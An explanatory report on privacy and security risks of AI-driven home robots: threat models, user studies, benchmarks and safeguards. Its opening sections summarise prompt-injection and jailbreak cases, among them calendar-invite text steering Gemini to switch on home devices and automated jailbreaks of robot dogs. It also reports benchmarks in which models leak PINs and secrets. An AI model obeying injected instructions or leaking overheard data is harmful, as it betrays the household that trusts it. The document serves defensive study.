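An attacker may not need access to the server. In prompt injection, an AI model mistakes text, speech or an image in its input for an instruction and follows it. Conventional software keeps commands separate from data, but a language model receives its maker's rules, the owner's request and whatever the robot has just read or heard as one stream, and it can rely only on its training to tell them apart. A leaflet on the doormat or a voice on television could therefore act as a command. A strong password does not prevent this, because the robot carries out the instruction with the permissions its owner gave it.

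The clearest published case in a home involves an assistant rather than a robot. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes how text planted in a calendar invitation led Google's Gemini to open windows, switch on lights and start a boiler through Google Home when the user had only asked about meetings. The attack worked on the product customers had at the time, but the demonstration does not establish how often it would work. Google has released several newer Gemini models since.

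*VisualLeakBench* (2026) measured the success rates of attacks that used pictures containing unsafe text or personal data, first on the unmodified models and then with a protective measure in place.

| Model | Unsafe text succeeded | With protection | Personal data succeeded | With protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.2% | 54.0% | 20.4% | 0% |
| Claude 4.7 | 36.4% | 18.8% | 66.0% | 3.6% |
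| Gemini 3.1 FL | 75.6% | 38.0% | 85.6% | 0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74.8% | 39.6% | 84.4% | 0% |

The protection almost eliminated leaks of personal data but stopped far fewer of the unsafe texts. This makes sense because card numbers look much alike, while a harmful sentence can take any form. When the models also had tools, they passed on 92.5% of the PINs in the images. With protection they passed on none, though 20% of email addresses still got through. A home robot might leak a PIN from a note beside the alarm panel in the same way, but these models were tested on images, not in a robot moving around a house. Makers have since released stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

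Attacks on real robots have mostly been jailbreaks, in which the person giving the orders uses prompts to get past the model's safeguards. Choi's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* reports a 100% success rate for an automated method whose targets included robot dogs. Gong and colleagues list a Unitree Go2 among the robots that researchers have manipulated into harmful behaviour, and cite another study that did the same to embodied models through speech. A jailbreak requires someone to address the robot, which in a home could be a visitor or a teenager. People who never enter the house can also attack the robot through prompt injection.

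DARKNAVY's Shanghai demonstration, which spread an infection between two Unitree humanoids, also began with speech. According to *some humanoid robots can be hacked through voice commands demonstration shows* (2025), which relays a Yicai Global report, the researchers used voice commands and a software flaw to take over a robot that ran on an AI agent. It is unclear from that account whether the agent obeyed words it should have ignored or the words triggered an ordinary bug. An update can permanently remove a bug, but nobody has found a comparable fix for a model's tendency to follow instructions it should ignore. *PromptShield Home* (2026) proposes a defence for smart-home agents against instructions that arrive through images and sound.

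### Repeating what it heard

Even without an attacker, the robot may have to decide for itself whether to share private information it has overheard. Suppose Maria tells her husband that she has Parkinson's disease while the robot is emptying the dishwasher. Later, a guest notices her hand shaking and asks the robot whether she is ill.

Contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004, explains why a truthful answer would still violate Maria's privacy. The theory holds that sharing information preserves privacy when it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* lists five parts of such a norm: the type of information, its subject, its sender, its recipient and the condition under which it is shared. The robot's answer would still be medical information about Maria, but the robot would be sharing it instead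 of Maria, a guest would receive it instead of her husband, and the condition that he keep it to himself would be gone.

If Maria collapsed and a paramedic asked the same question, the robot should probably answer. Neither a rule such as "never discuss health" nor one such as "answer every question" would serve her both then and on Saturday. The theory also applies before anyone asks the robot a question. Maria was speaking to her husband, so storing a copy of the conversation on the maker's server already sends it to a recipient she did not choose. *From bits to atoms* (2026) makes a similar point about images, which may be harmless when a robot takes them in a warehouse but highly sensitive in a hospital room or a home.

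The robot also has to identify who is talking to it. In *Designing Robots for Families* (2026), which placed robots in family homes, one robot mistook a daughter for her mother and gave her the mother's reminder. Recognising faces correctly would solve only part of the problem, because a robot could identify Maria and her guest and still tell the guest Maria's private information. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026), which tests AI agents in shared virtual environments, distinguishes keeping people's identities apart from limiting what the agent reveals about one person to another.

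People don't always agree on the norms either. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* cites a survey of 300 ChatGPT users, whose judgements of what was appropriate depended more on safeguards such as anonymisation than on how trustworthy the recipient was. Some families would be glad for the robot to explain Maria's illness so that she doesn't have to.

### How well models judge privacy

*Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (Shen, Li and Li, 2025) tested the privacy judgement of 16 models using written descriptions of what a robot would see and hear. In one scene, somebody hides a gift on a desk and the robot is then told to move everything off it. The models' plans disturbed the private item in 71% to 98% of trials. GPT-5, set to reason at length, chose correctly every time when it had to pick the best of three ready-made actions, but its own plans violated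 privacy in 78% of trials.

In *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced most of the descriptions with images, video and sound, and tested 12 newer models. In one scenario, a person wants to keep some pill bottles out of the children's sight because they might ask questions. Somebody who doesn't know this later asks the robot to move everything on the desk to a public filing cabinet. The model was given three actions, one of which would expose the secret, and had to select every acceptable one.

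Gemini 3.1 Pro selected exactly the right pair in 51% of cases, compared with 14% for random choice. No model from another maker scored above 30%, although GPT-5.4 has no result on this part. Gemini mostly erred on the side of caution. About 93% of its selections kept the secret, but it left out roughly a quarter of the harmless actions. Several other models tended to approve all three actions, including the one that exposed the bottles. Extra reasoning did not reliably help, and it cut Qwen3.5's score from 30% to 18%.

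The models also struggled with etiquette that didn't involve secrets. Asked to deliver water, nine out of ten chose to talk to the resident even when the resident was on the phone. No model picked the most appropriate action more than 65% of the time in such scenes. Some made the opposite mistake and knocked on the door of an empty office. Replacing the sound with text made little difference, so trouble processing audio does not explain the errors.

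Kim and colleagues' test is more recent and includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The model controls a robot that can walk, search rooms and hand things over, while another model plays the residents. The test has 750 scored episodes across six simulated weeks. In one episode, Theo asks the robot to keep a wedding slideshow secret from his fiancée, Aria. When she asks about it, the robot fails if it reveals the slideshow, hints at it or lies.

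All the leading models did worst in the simulated week built around several people with competing wishes. They were generally good at remembering but weaker at working out what another person knows or believes. In a household with secrets, such a robot would easily recall Maria's diagnosis but might misjudge whether her guest already knows about it. A robotics company and a games company did the research, and they also used the test to show that their own training improved a smaller model. Their automatic judge agreed with the majority of human raters on about 90% of sampled items.

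AI models can appear safer in written tests. Shen and colleagues found that Gemini and GPT-5 models leaked no secrets in an established text-based test. But *PrivacyAlign* (2026) reports that the best models still leaked sensitive information 38.3% of the time on PrivacyLens, a written test that examines the final action an AI agent takes with its tools. On another test, GPT-5.5 broke privacy rules only 2.6% of the time, but it had also supplied the labels that defined a violation.

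Even the newest models can still recognise a risk when asked about it but fail to avoid it when acting. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tests models on a set of 91 household hazards. In one scene, GPT-6 Astra recognised the danger to a cat in a doorway when researchers asked about it, but when it controlled the robot, it closed the door and hit the cat. That test concerns physical safety, but a model could similarly reveal a secret it had correctly identified.

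All of these tests are simulations, and the human ratings behind the first two came from five university-based raters who used American norms. The tests also focus on what a robot does with private information it already has, so a model would get little credit for declining to store Maria's diagnosis.

### Could the robot refuse?

A model with good judgement could stop misuse that ordinary security checks allow. Suppose Maria's former partner still has a valid login and asks the robot to repeat what she said last night. The server would accept the request because the user is authorised and the request is permitted. A model might recognise that the request is improper, refuse it, and tell Maria that somebody asked.

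Some evidence suggests that models can do parts of this. The altered Eiliko still warned against the stranger's car, and the protective measure in *VisualLeakBench* nearly ended leaks of personal data. Models also do well when privacy should give way to safety. Shen and colleagues tested emergencies such as a cry for help from a neighbouring flat. The models they report chose the right one of two actions at least 95% of the time, and GPT-5 always did. When the models judged one action at a time, their accuracy fell to between 81% and 95%.

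All of those scenes contained a real reason to intervene, so the test can't measure false alarms. Suppose each of 10,000 robots wrongly reports an emergency once in 1,000 days, and a real emergency occurs in each home once in 10,000 days. The fleet would then raise ten false alarms and one genuine alarm a day. Police would soon stop responding, and some families would have officers at the door because of a loud film.

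Refusal also protects only information that someone asks the robot for. Azdoufal read the Eiliko conversations from the company's systems, where a refusal by the robot could not protect them. Somebody who can rewrite the model's instructions can probably also stop it from refusing. A model that checks for suspicious requests has to analyse everyone's requests, which may add to the profile that puts the household at risk.

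One parent in *Designing Robots for Families*, who handled confidential client information at home, put the robot in privacy mode during the working day instead of relying on its judgement. To do the same, Maria would have had to remember the robot before she started to speak. A warning about the former partner's request would reach her only if the robot sent warnings to her and not to whoever set up the account.

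## Whom should a home robot be protected against, and on whose behalf?

The maker of a home robot has to decide whom the robot should protect. Security engineers record such decisions in a threat model, a statement of what to protect, for whom, against whom, and what those adversaries can do. Threat models usually start from an average user, which for a consumer product means the buyer. But a home robot also records the buyer's children, flatmates, guests, cleaner and sometimes neighbours, and in some homes these people need protection from the buyer.

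### What people worry about before anyone mentions privacy

Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 adults in the United States in March and April 2024 for *Is it always watching?*. All owned a smart-home device and had used an AI chatbot, but most knew little about social robots. The researchers described a robot that combined the features of five real ones, including Eilik, made by the company whose Eiliko later exposed users' conversations. Participants believed a robot company wanted their feedback, and the researchers did not bring up privacy until the last part of the interview.

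Most participants (the paper uses "most" for 55% to 75%, or 11 to 14 people) had little or no worry about buying the robot for themselves, but most had at least one concern about buying it for a child. About half worried that a shared robot would leak one person's information to another. A few were mainly concerned about bystanders' privacy. One woman said a robot she had bought should not become "a vehicle through which I can be abused and harassed by others".

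Bell's participants had only a description of the robot, and few were concerned that it could move. In the study by Li and colleagues, all 36 participants worried that a roaming robot would compromise their privacy at home. They had corrected a floor plan of their home and spent the session with a robot in the room. People without a robot may think of it as a smart speaker until they see it move, though Li's set-up may also have steered participants towards the worry. A maker that only asks buyers what they want protected will probably hear too little about movement.

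Neither study interviewed guests or cleaners. Bell's participants also spoke on behalf of children and elderly parents, who might have answered differently.

### Agreement from people who never saw the terms

*For You, Not for Everyone* (2026) identifies two privacy risks that arise when bystanders are near a robot. The robot may collect information about them, and they may learn something about the robot's user. Features for visitors can address the second risk but do almost nothing about the first.

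About half of Li's households wanted to restrict what guests could do with a robot. The researchers recommend a guest mode that stops visitors from accessing the household's data or giving the robot tasks without permission. These measures protect the household from guests, but the robot could still record them. Some participants were uncomfortable with this and suggested unplugging the robot or asking guests first. One couple in their sixties said they would explain what the robot can and cannot do and let visitors decide.

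A robot that stops recording around strangers has to check each face or voice to find out who is a stranger, so it processes a guest's features before the guest has agreed to anything. A Virginia man raises a similar issue in a lawsuit alleging that Ring doorbells gather and store data about people without their consent (Miller, 2026, *Amazon sued over Ring facial recognition technology*).

A guest who objects to being monitored can usually leave, but a nanny or cleaner who objects may lose their job. He, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 domestic workers in the UK for *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron*. All regularly encountered smart cameras or speakers with AI features in their employers' homes, and all were concerned about the cameras. One Filipino nanny described an earlier live-in job with cameras in her bedroom. Another worker recalled a camera that turned towards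 her while she was holding a crying baby. Some feared that employers would use motion and crying alerts to judge how quickly they responded.

Several workers felt unable to refuse because they might lose their job, their visa or future placements. The researchers call such consent "largely nominal" and count the agencies that place workers among the adversaries. Participants said that agencies sided with employers and gave no privacy training, and that a vague word such as "CCTV" in a contract could cover cameras that detect sound.

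Recordings and other data about a worker can also remain in the home after the job ends. The worker whose employer's camera had followed her found a predecessor's name still stored in the household's smart speaker, and asked, "what about mine?" A robot that builds a profile of everyone it meets would keep much more. Another participant wanted contracts to require employers to erase recordings when a job ends, unless the worker asks them to keep some. That exception makes sense because a recording can help a nanny when her memory of an incident differs from a child's.

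These are the workers' own accounts, and they concern cameras and speakers rather than robots. The researchers did not interview employers or inspect devices. The problem also exists outside Britain. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026) describes domestic workers in Jordan who found smart-home surveillance intrusive and restrictive. In 2022, when the study began, Jordan had no formal data protection law governing smart homes, so each household made its own rules.

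Workers who cannot refuse consent and small children who cannot understand a consent screen depend on a robot that records less, deletes recordings sooner and makes it obvious when it is recording. Better wording on the screen would do little for them.

### The adversaries

The table lists who might misuse a home robot, based on the published incidents, and marks where the evidence comes only from cameras or speakers.

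| Adversary | Access | Likely aim | Documented case | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant criminals | Stolen passwords or a server fault | Harassment, blackmail, selling videos | Ecovacs X2 takeovers, 2024 | Ownership checks on the server, and a second login step |
| People within radio range | A flaw in the robot's Bluetooth | Spying on or frightening one household | Researchers' demonstrations on Ecovacs and Unitree robots; no known attack on a home | Secure pairing, and updates that reach every robot |
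| Company staff and contractors | Their jobs | Curiosity, sexual interest, swapping work tips | iRobot test images, 2020 | Access only to what a task needs, with a log that someone checks |
| The company itself | Everything the robot sends | Training models, improving products, marketing | Complaints by iRobot's testers, which the company disputes | Collecting less |
| A later buyer of the company | Stored data, and control of future policy | Profit from the data | iRobot's sale to Picea, 2026; no known misuse | Early deletion, and terms that bind the buyer |
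| Governments | Legal orders, emergency requests, pressure on the maker | Evidence or intelligence | Ring's answers to search warrants; **no known robot case** | Encryption that the maker cannot undo |
| An abusive partner or relative | A valid password, and often the victim's phone | Control, or proof of an affair | A husband's secret recording in Taiwan | Signals and switches that work without the account |
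| An employer of domestic workers | The owner's account | Checking on work | Interviews about cameras; **no known robot case** | Disclosure, private areas, deletion when the job ends |

Stored recordings matter to five of these adversaries: criminals, staff, the company, any buyer of the company, and governments. Deleting recordings early would leave them less to find, but it would not stop someone with the password from watching live.

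### Someone who already has the password

*Your robotic vacuum is a witness* (Fradella, Grispos and Joun, 2026) describes a man in Taiwan who found signs in September 2023 that his wife was having an affair. Three months later, he opened their robot vacuum's app to speak to her and saw an intimate encounter through the robot's live camera. He recorded it, sued his wife and her lover, and won about $16,000. The Taoyuan District Court then sentenced him to five months in jail and fined him about $4,700 for recording private activity without consent.

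According to TechSpot, a wife argued that the lights and sensors on a robot vacuum were not enough to warn her that it was filming. Her husband replied that the civil court had accepted the footage. The criminal court decided that marriage does not override a person's right to privacy.

The husband had a valid login that allowed him to open the camera, so a stronger password would not have kept him out. The reports describe no violence, and he seems to have come across the scene by chance, but a controlling partner would have the same access.

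Extra login steps add little protection against an abusive partner. *Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers* (2025) describes spying on a partner as the most common form of domestic abuse through technology. The abuser often already has access to shared devices and accounts, including the partner's phone, so a security code sent to that phone may reach the abuser as well.

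The usual advice can make things worse. If a woman changes the password, her partner may be locked out and realise that she knows. If the account is his, she may not be able to change the password. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026), a study of online support for people facing such abuse, takes its title from advice that works technically but is not safe to follow.

Separate user profiles, which Li's participants wanted, work best between people of equal standing, such as flatmates. In many homes one person administers the devices and sets the rules for everyone else. A domestic worker in the study by He and colleagues said that in her own family only her father could delete or share the camera's recordings. *Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments* (2024) notes that victims of partner abuse worry about shared accounts, remote viewing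 and logs. An access log might show a wife when her husband opened the camera, but it might also show him that she had tried to turn it off.

Abusers can already spy on a partner without a robot, and the *SecureWhispers* paper cites a survey of online shops that found more than 2,000 devices suitable for doing so. But a hidden camera looks suspicious once found, whereas there is a good reason for a robot vacuum to be in the bedroom. The vacuum is also harder to avoid than a fixed camera.

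It is unknown how often this happens with robots. The studies mostly cover phones, cameras and other smart devices, and the Taiwanese husband's recording came to light because he used it in court.

A controlling spouse can log in to a home robot just as a worried one can, so protections have to work for whoever is in the room. A loud signal during remote viewing, a lens cover, and an off switch that needs no account would help the person being watched. These measures would not make them safe, because an abuser may notice that the robot has gone offline and demand to know why.

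### Police and governments

Police can seek a recording from the device's owner or from the company that stores it. After a man died in a friend's hot tub, Arkansas prosecutors charged the friend with murder and sought recordings from his Amazon Echo, Fradella and colleagues write. Privacy International, a campaign group, expects data from home devices to support or contradict other evidence more often than it decides a case.

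Ring has published how it answered search warrants in 2019 (*Law Enforcement Information Requests*) and 2020 (*Law Enforcement Information Requests in 2020*, 2021).

| Search warrants to Ring | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 536 | 1,610 |
| Answered in full | 287 (54%) | 830 (52%) |
| Answered in part | 136 (25%) | 146 (9%) |
| Nothing provided | 113 (21%) | 634 (39%) |

The number of warrants tripled in a year, and the number that produced at least some information rose from 423 to 976. Part of the growth may reflect more cameras in use. The counts also don't separate the warrants that Ring resisted from those for which it had nothing to give. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that legal demands rose another 65% in 2021, which would bring them from 1,900 in 2020 to roughly 3,100. Ring reports national security requests only as a range, 0 to 249 a year, because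 US law forbids it to give the exact number.

Ring says it does not hand over recordings in response to subpoenas but may do so under a valid search warrant. It also makes an exception for emergencies. By July 2022, it had given police 11 videos that year without a warrant or the owner's consent (Fortune, 2022). Amazon said that in each case Ring had decided in good faith that someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Without such exceptions, a company might withhold a video that could save a kidnapped child. But Ring made these decisions itself, and Amazon did not say which videos it had shared.

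Ring has also changed how closely it works with police. It stopped letting them ask users for footage through its app, which Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, welcomed in the ABA Journal as "a step in the right direction". In September 2025 it reintroduced the requests in a new form with Axon, the maker of Tasers and police body cameras, according to WBUR's *Ring says police partnerships help solve crimes* (2025). Ring also planned a partnership with Flock, which runs a large network of number-plate cameras, but cancelled it after objections, as Representative Krishnamoorthi (2026) noted in a letter to the company.

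An owner who agrees to a police request may hand over pictures of guests and neighbours who had no say. Face recognition would make those pictures more useful to police. When a senator asked whether Ring shares face data with law enforcement, Amazon (2025) referred him to its published guidelines on police requests.

Encryption can prevent a company from giving police its customers' footage. Ring began to roll out new default encryption in August 2026, and TechSpot's *Ring rolls out new privacy-focused encryption* (2026) suggests that it could limit what the company can give police. Consumer Reports explains that with Ring's optional end-to-end encryption, police cannot get the footage from the company even with a legal order. They can still serve an order on the owner, who would then at least know about the demand.

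Most of these requests probably concerned doorbells. A robot's recordings would show far more of a household's life. *So fresh so clean* (2024), a forensic study of the data Roomba vacuums store in the cloud, warns that this data could help police profile people's behaviour and identify objects in their homes.

Ring is moving into home robots with an indoor drone that flies preset paths and takes off when a sensor or alarm is triggered. In *Amazon Ring’s New Indoor Surveillance Drone Is Not Compatible with Privacy*, Guariglia and Budington (2026) advise customers to think twice before buying one.

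Because someone at the company may be able to steer a humanoid, police could conceivably use one to search a home. TechRadar quotes a Reddit user who imagined police ordering a 1X operator to do this through NEO while the owner was out. The user added that this would not be legal, but that police with a warrant could see stored footage. TechRadar thought it very unlikely that anyone would search a home this way. A warrant for stored recordings is more ordinary, and makers can limit what they could be ordered to produce by keeping fewer recordings.

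### Foreign makers or careless ones?

Analysts disagree about which of these adversaries deserves the most attention. Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, emphasises robots that send data to servers in China in its report *Hacking Embodied AI*. Its main example is Unitree's G1 humanoid, which researchers found sending data to outside servers every 300 seconds without the operator's knowledge. In the report's imagined worst case, a munitions factory buys 100 foreign humanoids, which pass its layout and production methods to a rival state.

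*Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, from CIIRC, a robotics institute at the Czech Technical University, interprets the same evidence more cautiously. Direct public evidence about the G1 comes mainly from two 2025 studies by Alias Robotics, which sells robot defences. The institute accepts that the risk is documented but notes that nobody has independently replicated the findings at scale across firmware versions.

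The longer study's examples of data the robot sent include battery status, motor positions and readings from motion sensors. The robot had more than 40 data streams running, including sound, camera images and lidar. The study describes these as suitable for transmission, which does not mean that the robot sent them all. Recorded Future's article says the transmitted data "potentially" included audio and video, but one of its captions omits "potentially". Even status data can be revealing over time, since motor positions and movement show how and when people use the robot.

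The published incidents fit carelessness better than foreign espionage. American companies were responsible for the iRobot, Ring and Wyze failures, and Shark's server fault resembled that of DJI, a Chinese company. Three of the four makers whose robots outsiders could take over were Chinese, but that proves little because Chinese companies ship most of the world's robot vacuums. No public evidence links any of these cases to a government. Recorded Future presents the Ecovacs attacks as an early sign of what is coming, although they involved shouted slurs rather than spying.

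These incidents are a weak test of the other view, because an intruder who shouts through a vacuum gets noticed, while a government that quietly orders a company to hand over data may leave no public trace. The incidents show that negligence is common, but state access could be common too without appearing among them.

Which makers are foreign also depends on where the household is. For a family in Germany, iRobot and Ring were foreign makers too, and American courts can order an American company to produce recordings. He et al. cite a study in which migrant domestic workers in the UK were more concerned about government surveillance and online harassment than about monitoring by their employers. The workers may well have had the UK government in mind.

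A household's circumstances should therefore decide which threats to address first. A soldier, a diplomat or a dissident in exile has good reason to ask which government could put pressure on a maker. A family without such connections has more to fear from a badly checked server or a relative with the password. Better-checked servers would also benefit the soldier, because a foreign intelligence service could exploit a fault like DJI's without the company's help.

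## Which technical safeguards work, and what do they cost?

Some of the most effective safeguards protect a household without making the robot less useful. DJI and Shark fixed their server faults, and their vacuums cleaned as well as before. Other safeguards involve a trade-off, because a robot cannot clean a bathroom well without seeing it, and a company cannot learn from recordings it is unable to read. No single safeguard stops every kind of attacker, and a few of the best-known safeguards stop only the rarer kinds.

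### Access checks and separate credentials

An access check authenticates and authorises every request that reaches the server. Each robot also needs its own credential, a secret that proves its identity to the server. These two measures work only together. The Hookii mowers that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues examined all used one credential, so no access check could have distinguished one mower from another. Shark's fault was in the access check, which let a certificate from one vacuum reach others.

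Together, the two measures stop strangers who have an ordinary account or a hacked robot of their own. They also let the maker cancel a stolen robot's credential without disconnecting the others. The maker has to install a different secret in every robot and update its list of owners when people resell their robots. Neither measure stops someone with the owner's password, or the employees who run the server. A compulsory second login step protects against guessed and reused passwords, but not against a partner who can use the owner's phone.

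### Signed updates and a promised support period

A signature lets a robot check where an update came from. The maker computes it from the update file with a private key, and the robot tests it with a matching public key and refuses any file that fails. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found no such check on two of the three robots they studied. The exoskeleton relied on a checksum, a short number that reveals accidental damage to a file, but anyone who alters the file can recalculate it. The window cleaner accepted update data from anyone in Bluetooth range, although the researchers sent it only harmless test data.

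A valid signature proves who made the software but not that the software is good. An intruder who steals the private key can sign anything, and a government could compel the maker to do the same. The robot must also refuse old versions, because an attacker could otherwise reinstall a signed update with a known flaw. Signature checks also restrict owners who want to run other software. If the maker goes out of business, the check will block an independent replacement unless the maker has published a way to switch it off.

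Signatures are of little use once the updates stop, so buyers also need a promised support period. Paying one engineer $150,000 a year for five years would add $7,500 to the cost of each robot in a batch of 100, which is more than four times the price of the Nori A3. Small humanoid makers, whose robots most need the promised support, will find it hardest to provide.

### Processing on the robot

A robot that interprets its images on board does not have to send them anywhere, so less data is available to the company's employees, a later buyer of the company or anyone with a court order. This does not protect against an intruder who controls the robot or someone who buys it second-hand, and a robot can hold a lot of data. One Hookii mower held more than 8.4 GB of logs and 456 MB of three-dimensional maps of its owner's property, and it had a mobile connection that bypassed the home router.

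On-board computing also adds expense and drains the battery. *Privacy-Preserving Structureless Visual Localization via Image Obfuscation (2026)* gives the example of a cleaning robot that has too little computing power to work out its position reliably, so it relies on a server. The researchers propose sending the server obfuscated images, but they did not measure how private these are because needs vary between users and applications.

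Even a powerful robot usually sends out some data, such as a map for a planning service or a log for engineers. In *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely*, Xu and Ayday (2026) used 120 simulated home scenes to test what an outsider could learn from such data. They represented the free floor space as a map with true measurements, a map with rescaled coordinates, and a bare network of connected places. The robot reached its goal every time with all three, by equally short routes. But an attacker could match the true-scale map to the right home 97% of the time, and the rescaled map 53% of the time.

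The bare network contained the least measurement data but leaked more than the rescaled map. In a second set of 120 simulated houses, the rescaled map leaked more. A maker therefore can't assume that a vaguer map is safer, and has to test each export. Real homes may be harder to match than these results suggest, because the attacker in these tests compared slightly altered copies of the same map, while a real attacker might have to compare scans from different days.

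Some safeguards barely affect the robot's performance. When the robot sent a planner its target region instead of the name of its target object, the attacker's score for guessing the object fell from 1.00 to 0.08, and the robot still succeeded 99.5% of the time. Blurring the shapes of obstacles worked less well, cutting the score for recognising objects from 0.70 to 0.56 and the score for detecting collisions from 1.00 to 0.95.

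### End-to-end encryption

With end-to-end encryption, only the robot and the owner's devices hold the keys, so the server passes on data it cannot read. DJI's Romo does not encrypt data this way. If Wyze's cameras had used end-to-end encryption, customers who received other people's thumbnails could not have opened them. It prevents staff, contractors, a later owner of the company and anyone who breaks into the server from reading the data, but police can still seek it from the owner.

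End-to-end encryption does not stop someone who has the owner's phone, or someone who has hacked the robot, where the pictures are still readable. It also leaves message sizes and times visible, so it would not hide the traffic patterns that revealed a Roomba's scheduled cleaning.

The main drawback of end-to-end encryption is that the company can't train a model on the recordings, have people label them or run alerts on its own servers. Viewing through a web browser or sharing a clip with a relative also becomes more awkward, because each new device needs a key. Remote help is still possible if the robot gives an operator's computer a key for one session, but that operator then sees everything. If end-to-end encryption is optional, as it is on Ring's cameras, and few people change the default, most homes won't have it. A humanoid maker whose business depends on customers' recordings would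 need another source of training data if it made encryption the default.

In theory, a company could process data without decrypting it. *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy* (Christie, Parekh and Losey, 2025) reports that running a neural network this way can take up to ten million times as long. At that rate, a movement that normally takes a tenth of a second to plan would take more than eleven days.

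The researchers themselves propose something less ambitious, the user key described earlier, which could be a password or a voice. Without it, a robot hides what it has learned about its owner. They tested this in simulations and on robot arms. They describe it as mimicking encryption, so there is no mathematical proof that an expert with the model file could not find the hidden behaviour.

### Cameras that never take a clear picture

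On-board processing and encryption both begin after the camera has formed a readable image. Several research groups have tried to intervene before that point. In *Privacy-Preserving Pose Estimation for Human-Robot Interaction* (2020), Xia, Tang and colleagues built on an earlier idea of covering a robot's cameras with translucent material, so that the robot sees people's shadows and estimates their poses from them. Such a robot might recognise a wave but could hardly distinguish small objects such as a cup and a candle.

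*Pre-capture Privacy via Adaptive Single-Pixel Imaging* (Sogabe, Sugimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a camera that builds up an image from a series of light measurements through changing patterns. Software chooses each pattern to avoid sampling the details of faces or number plates, while the rest of the picture stays clear. The protection covers only what the designers listed beforehand, so a hospital letter on the table would remain legible. Because the camera takes many measurements in sequence, it also works better for still scenes than for moving people.

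University of Sydney's *New privacy-preserving robotic cameras obscure images beyond human recognition* (2024) describes the best-known design, a camera that scrambles images in its optics and analogue electronics before they become digital data. The robot receives a distorted "fingerprint" of the scene, which is enough for certain tasks, and an intruder who took over its computer would find nothing clearer. The researchers tried and failed to reconstruct recognisable images, and invited others to try. In April 2024 they had not yet built a physical prototype. Orange, the French telecoms company, quotes them as saying that optical filtering was their main remaining challenge, and they hoped to solve it with a motorised mirror or an array of tiny mirrors.

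Lian, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Imaging for Privacy-Preserving Visual Sensing*, explain the limits of any fixed design of this sort. They write the camera's output as *y* = *Hx* + noise, where *x* is the scene and *H* describes how the optics mix its light. If *H* never changes and preserves enough information to rebuild the scene, anyone who learns *H* can rebuild it. If *H* destroys the private details, nobody can recover them, including the owner after a burglary. The Australian design can still be safe if it destroys enough, but such a camera would be hard to reuse for a chore that its designers did not foresee.

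Their alternative changes *H* at random for every frame and stores the settings separately, in encrypted form. Somebody with the settings can reconstruct the frame, which is otherwise a blur. They built a prototype and photographed 2,578 face images. A face-recognition program reached an AUC of 0.91 on the authorised reconstructions (0.5 is guessing). Without the settings, a detector could find a face in hardly any frames. Even when they favoured the attacker by keeping only the cases where a trained attack had recovered a detectable face, the AUC was only 0.67.

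The tests covered faces, so they give little evidence about whether a body, a bed or a room would stay hidden. Unlike a stored security recording, a moving robot's video is needed for navigation, so the robot would have to hold the current settings itself, and an intruder who controlled it could presumably read them. The method fits best where a robot keeps footage for possible later review, for example after an accident.

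A low-resolution sensor may be a more practical start. In two user studies for *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences (2026)*, people preferred robots that reduce resolution at the moment of capture. The detail they accepted depended on how close the robot was, and the researchers turned this into a setting users can adjust.

### Masks and no-go areas

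Masking hides selected parts of the picture after the camera captures it. If the robot masks a face before sending the video, the company never receives the face, but if the company's server does the masking, the original video exists there too.

*Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception* (Choi et al., 2025) describes a method that conceals listed objects as a robot works and calculates a probability that privacy has held. The method met over 95% of the privacy rules across several datasets, and robots operated normally while it ran. In one demonstration, the guarantee for a complete operation was 0.81, just above the user's requirement of 0.80. That guarantee would still allow a privacy failure in almost one operation in five, although the measured results were much better. If an operator connected daily, even a 3% failure rate would mean about one exposure a month.

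Masks therefore work well for protecting people from casual viewing by staff, but they are a poor defence against somebody who collects recordings and looks for places where the masking failed. They also make the robot less useful when a chore requires it to see what is masked, as when it has to find glasses that are on somebody's face.

With a no-go area, the household gives up only the robot's chores in that room. The limit restrains uncompromised software, and it also restrains a remote operator if the robot itself enforces it. An intruder who controls the robot can erase the no-go area, and may learn from the saved map which rooms the family most wants to protect. Most no-go areas limit where the robot drives but don't limit what it can sense. A humanoid outside the bedroom can look through the open door, and its microphones work from the hall. A more complete version would make the robot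 turn its cameras away and mute its microphones near the boundary. Closing the door does all of this more reliably for a robot vacuum.

### Shutters, switches and lights

A cover over the lens stops anyone from watching through the camera, including the company, an intruder and a husband with the password. A switch that physically cuts the microphone's power stops them from listening. Neither requires an account, so guests and cleaners can use them too. Bell and colleagues found that people expected tangible controls like these, along with signs that a robot is collecting data. When the user was a child, participants wanted the robot to ask permission each time it used the child's data.

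A vacuum that navigates by lidar can clean with its camera covered, though it may run over a cable. A humanoid can do almost nothing with its cameras covered, so a shutter will protect privacy only while the robot is parked.

A warning light is trustworthy only if software can't turn it off. The most reliable design wires the light to the camera's power line, so that the camera can't run without it. Software could turn off Ecovacs' warning sound, by contrast. Even a light that software can't turn off is less useful on a robot that navigates by camera, because the light will be on whenever the robot moves. People will soon ignore it, and it can't show whether anyone is watching remotely.

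Bystanders most need to know whether video is leaving the robot. One safeguard is a separate switch that cuts the robot's radios, including any mobile connection, while leaving its local functions running. This stops remote viewing and teleoperation, but it also blocks updates, so someone has to remember to turn the radios back on.

### Remote sessions

Approval for a remote session protects the household only if the robot enforces it. If the company's server records the approval and the robot just follows the server's instructions, an employee with enough access can bypass the approval step. In a stronger design, the robot withholds its video until somebody presses a button on its body or confirms a code on a registered phone. It then accepts one operator, for one task, until a fixed time. This adds some delay, and it prevents an operator from helping with a stove left on when the owner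 can't be reached.

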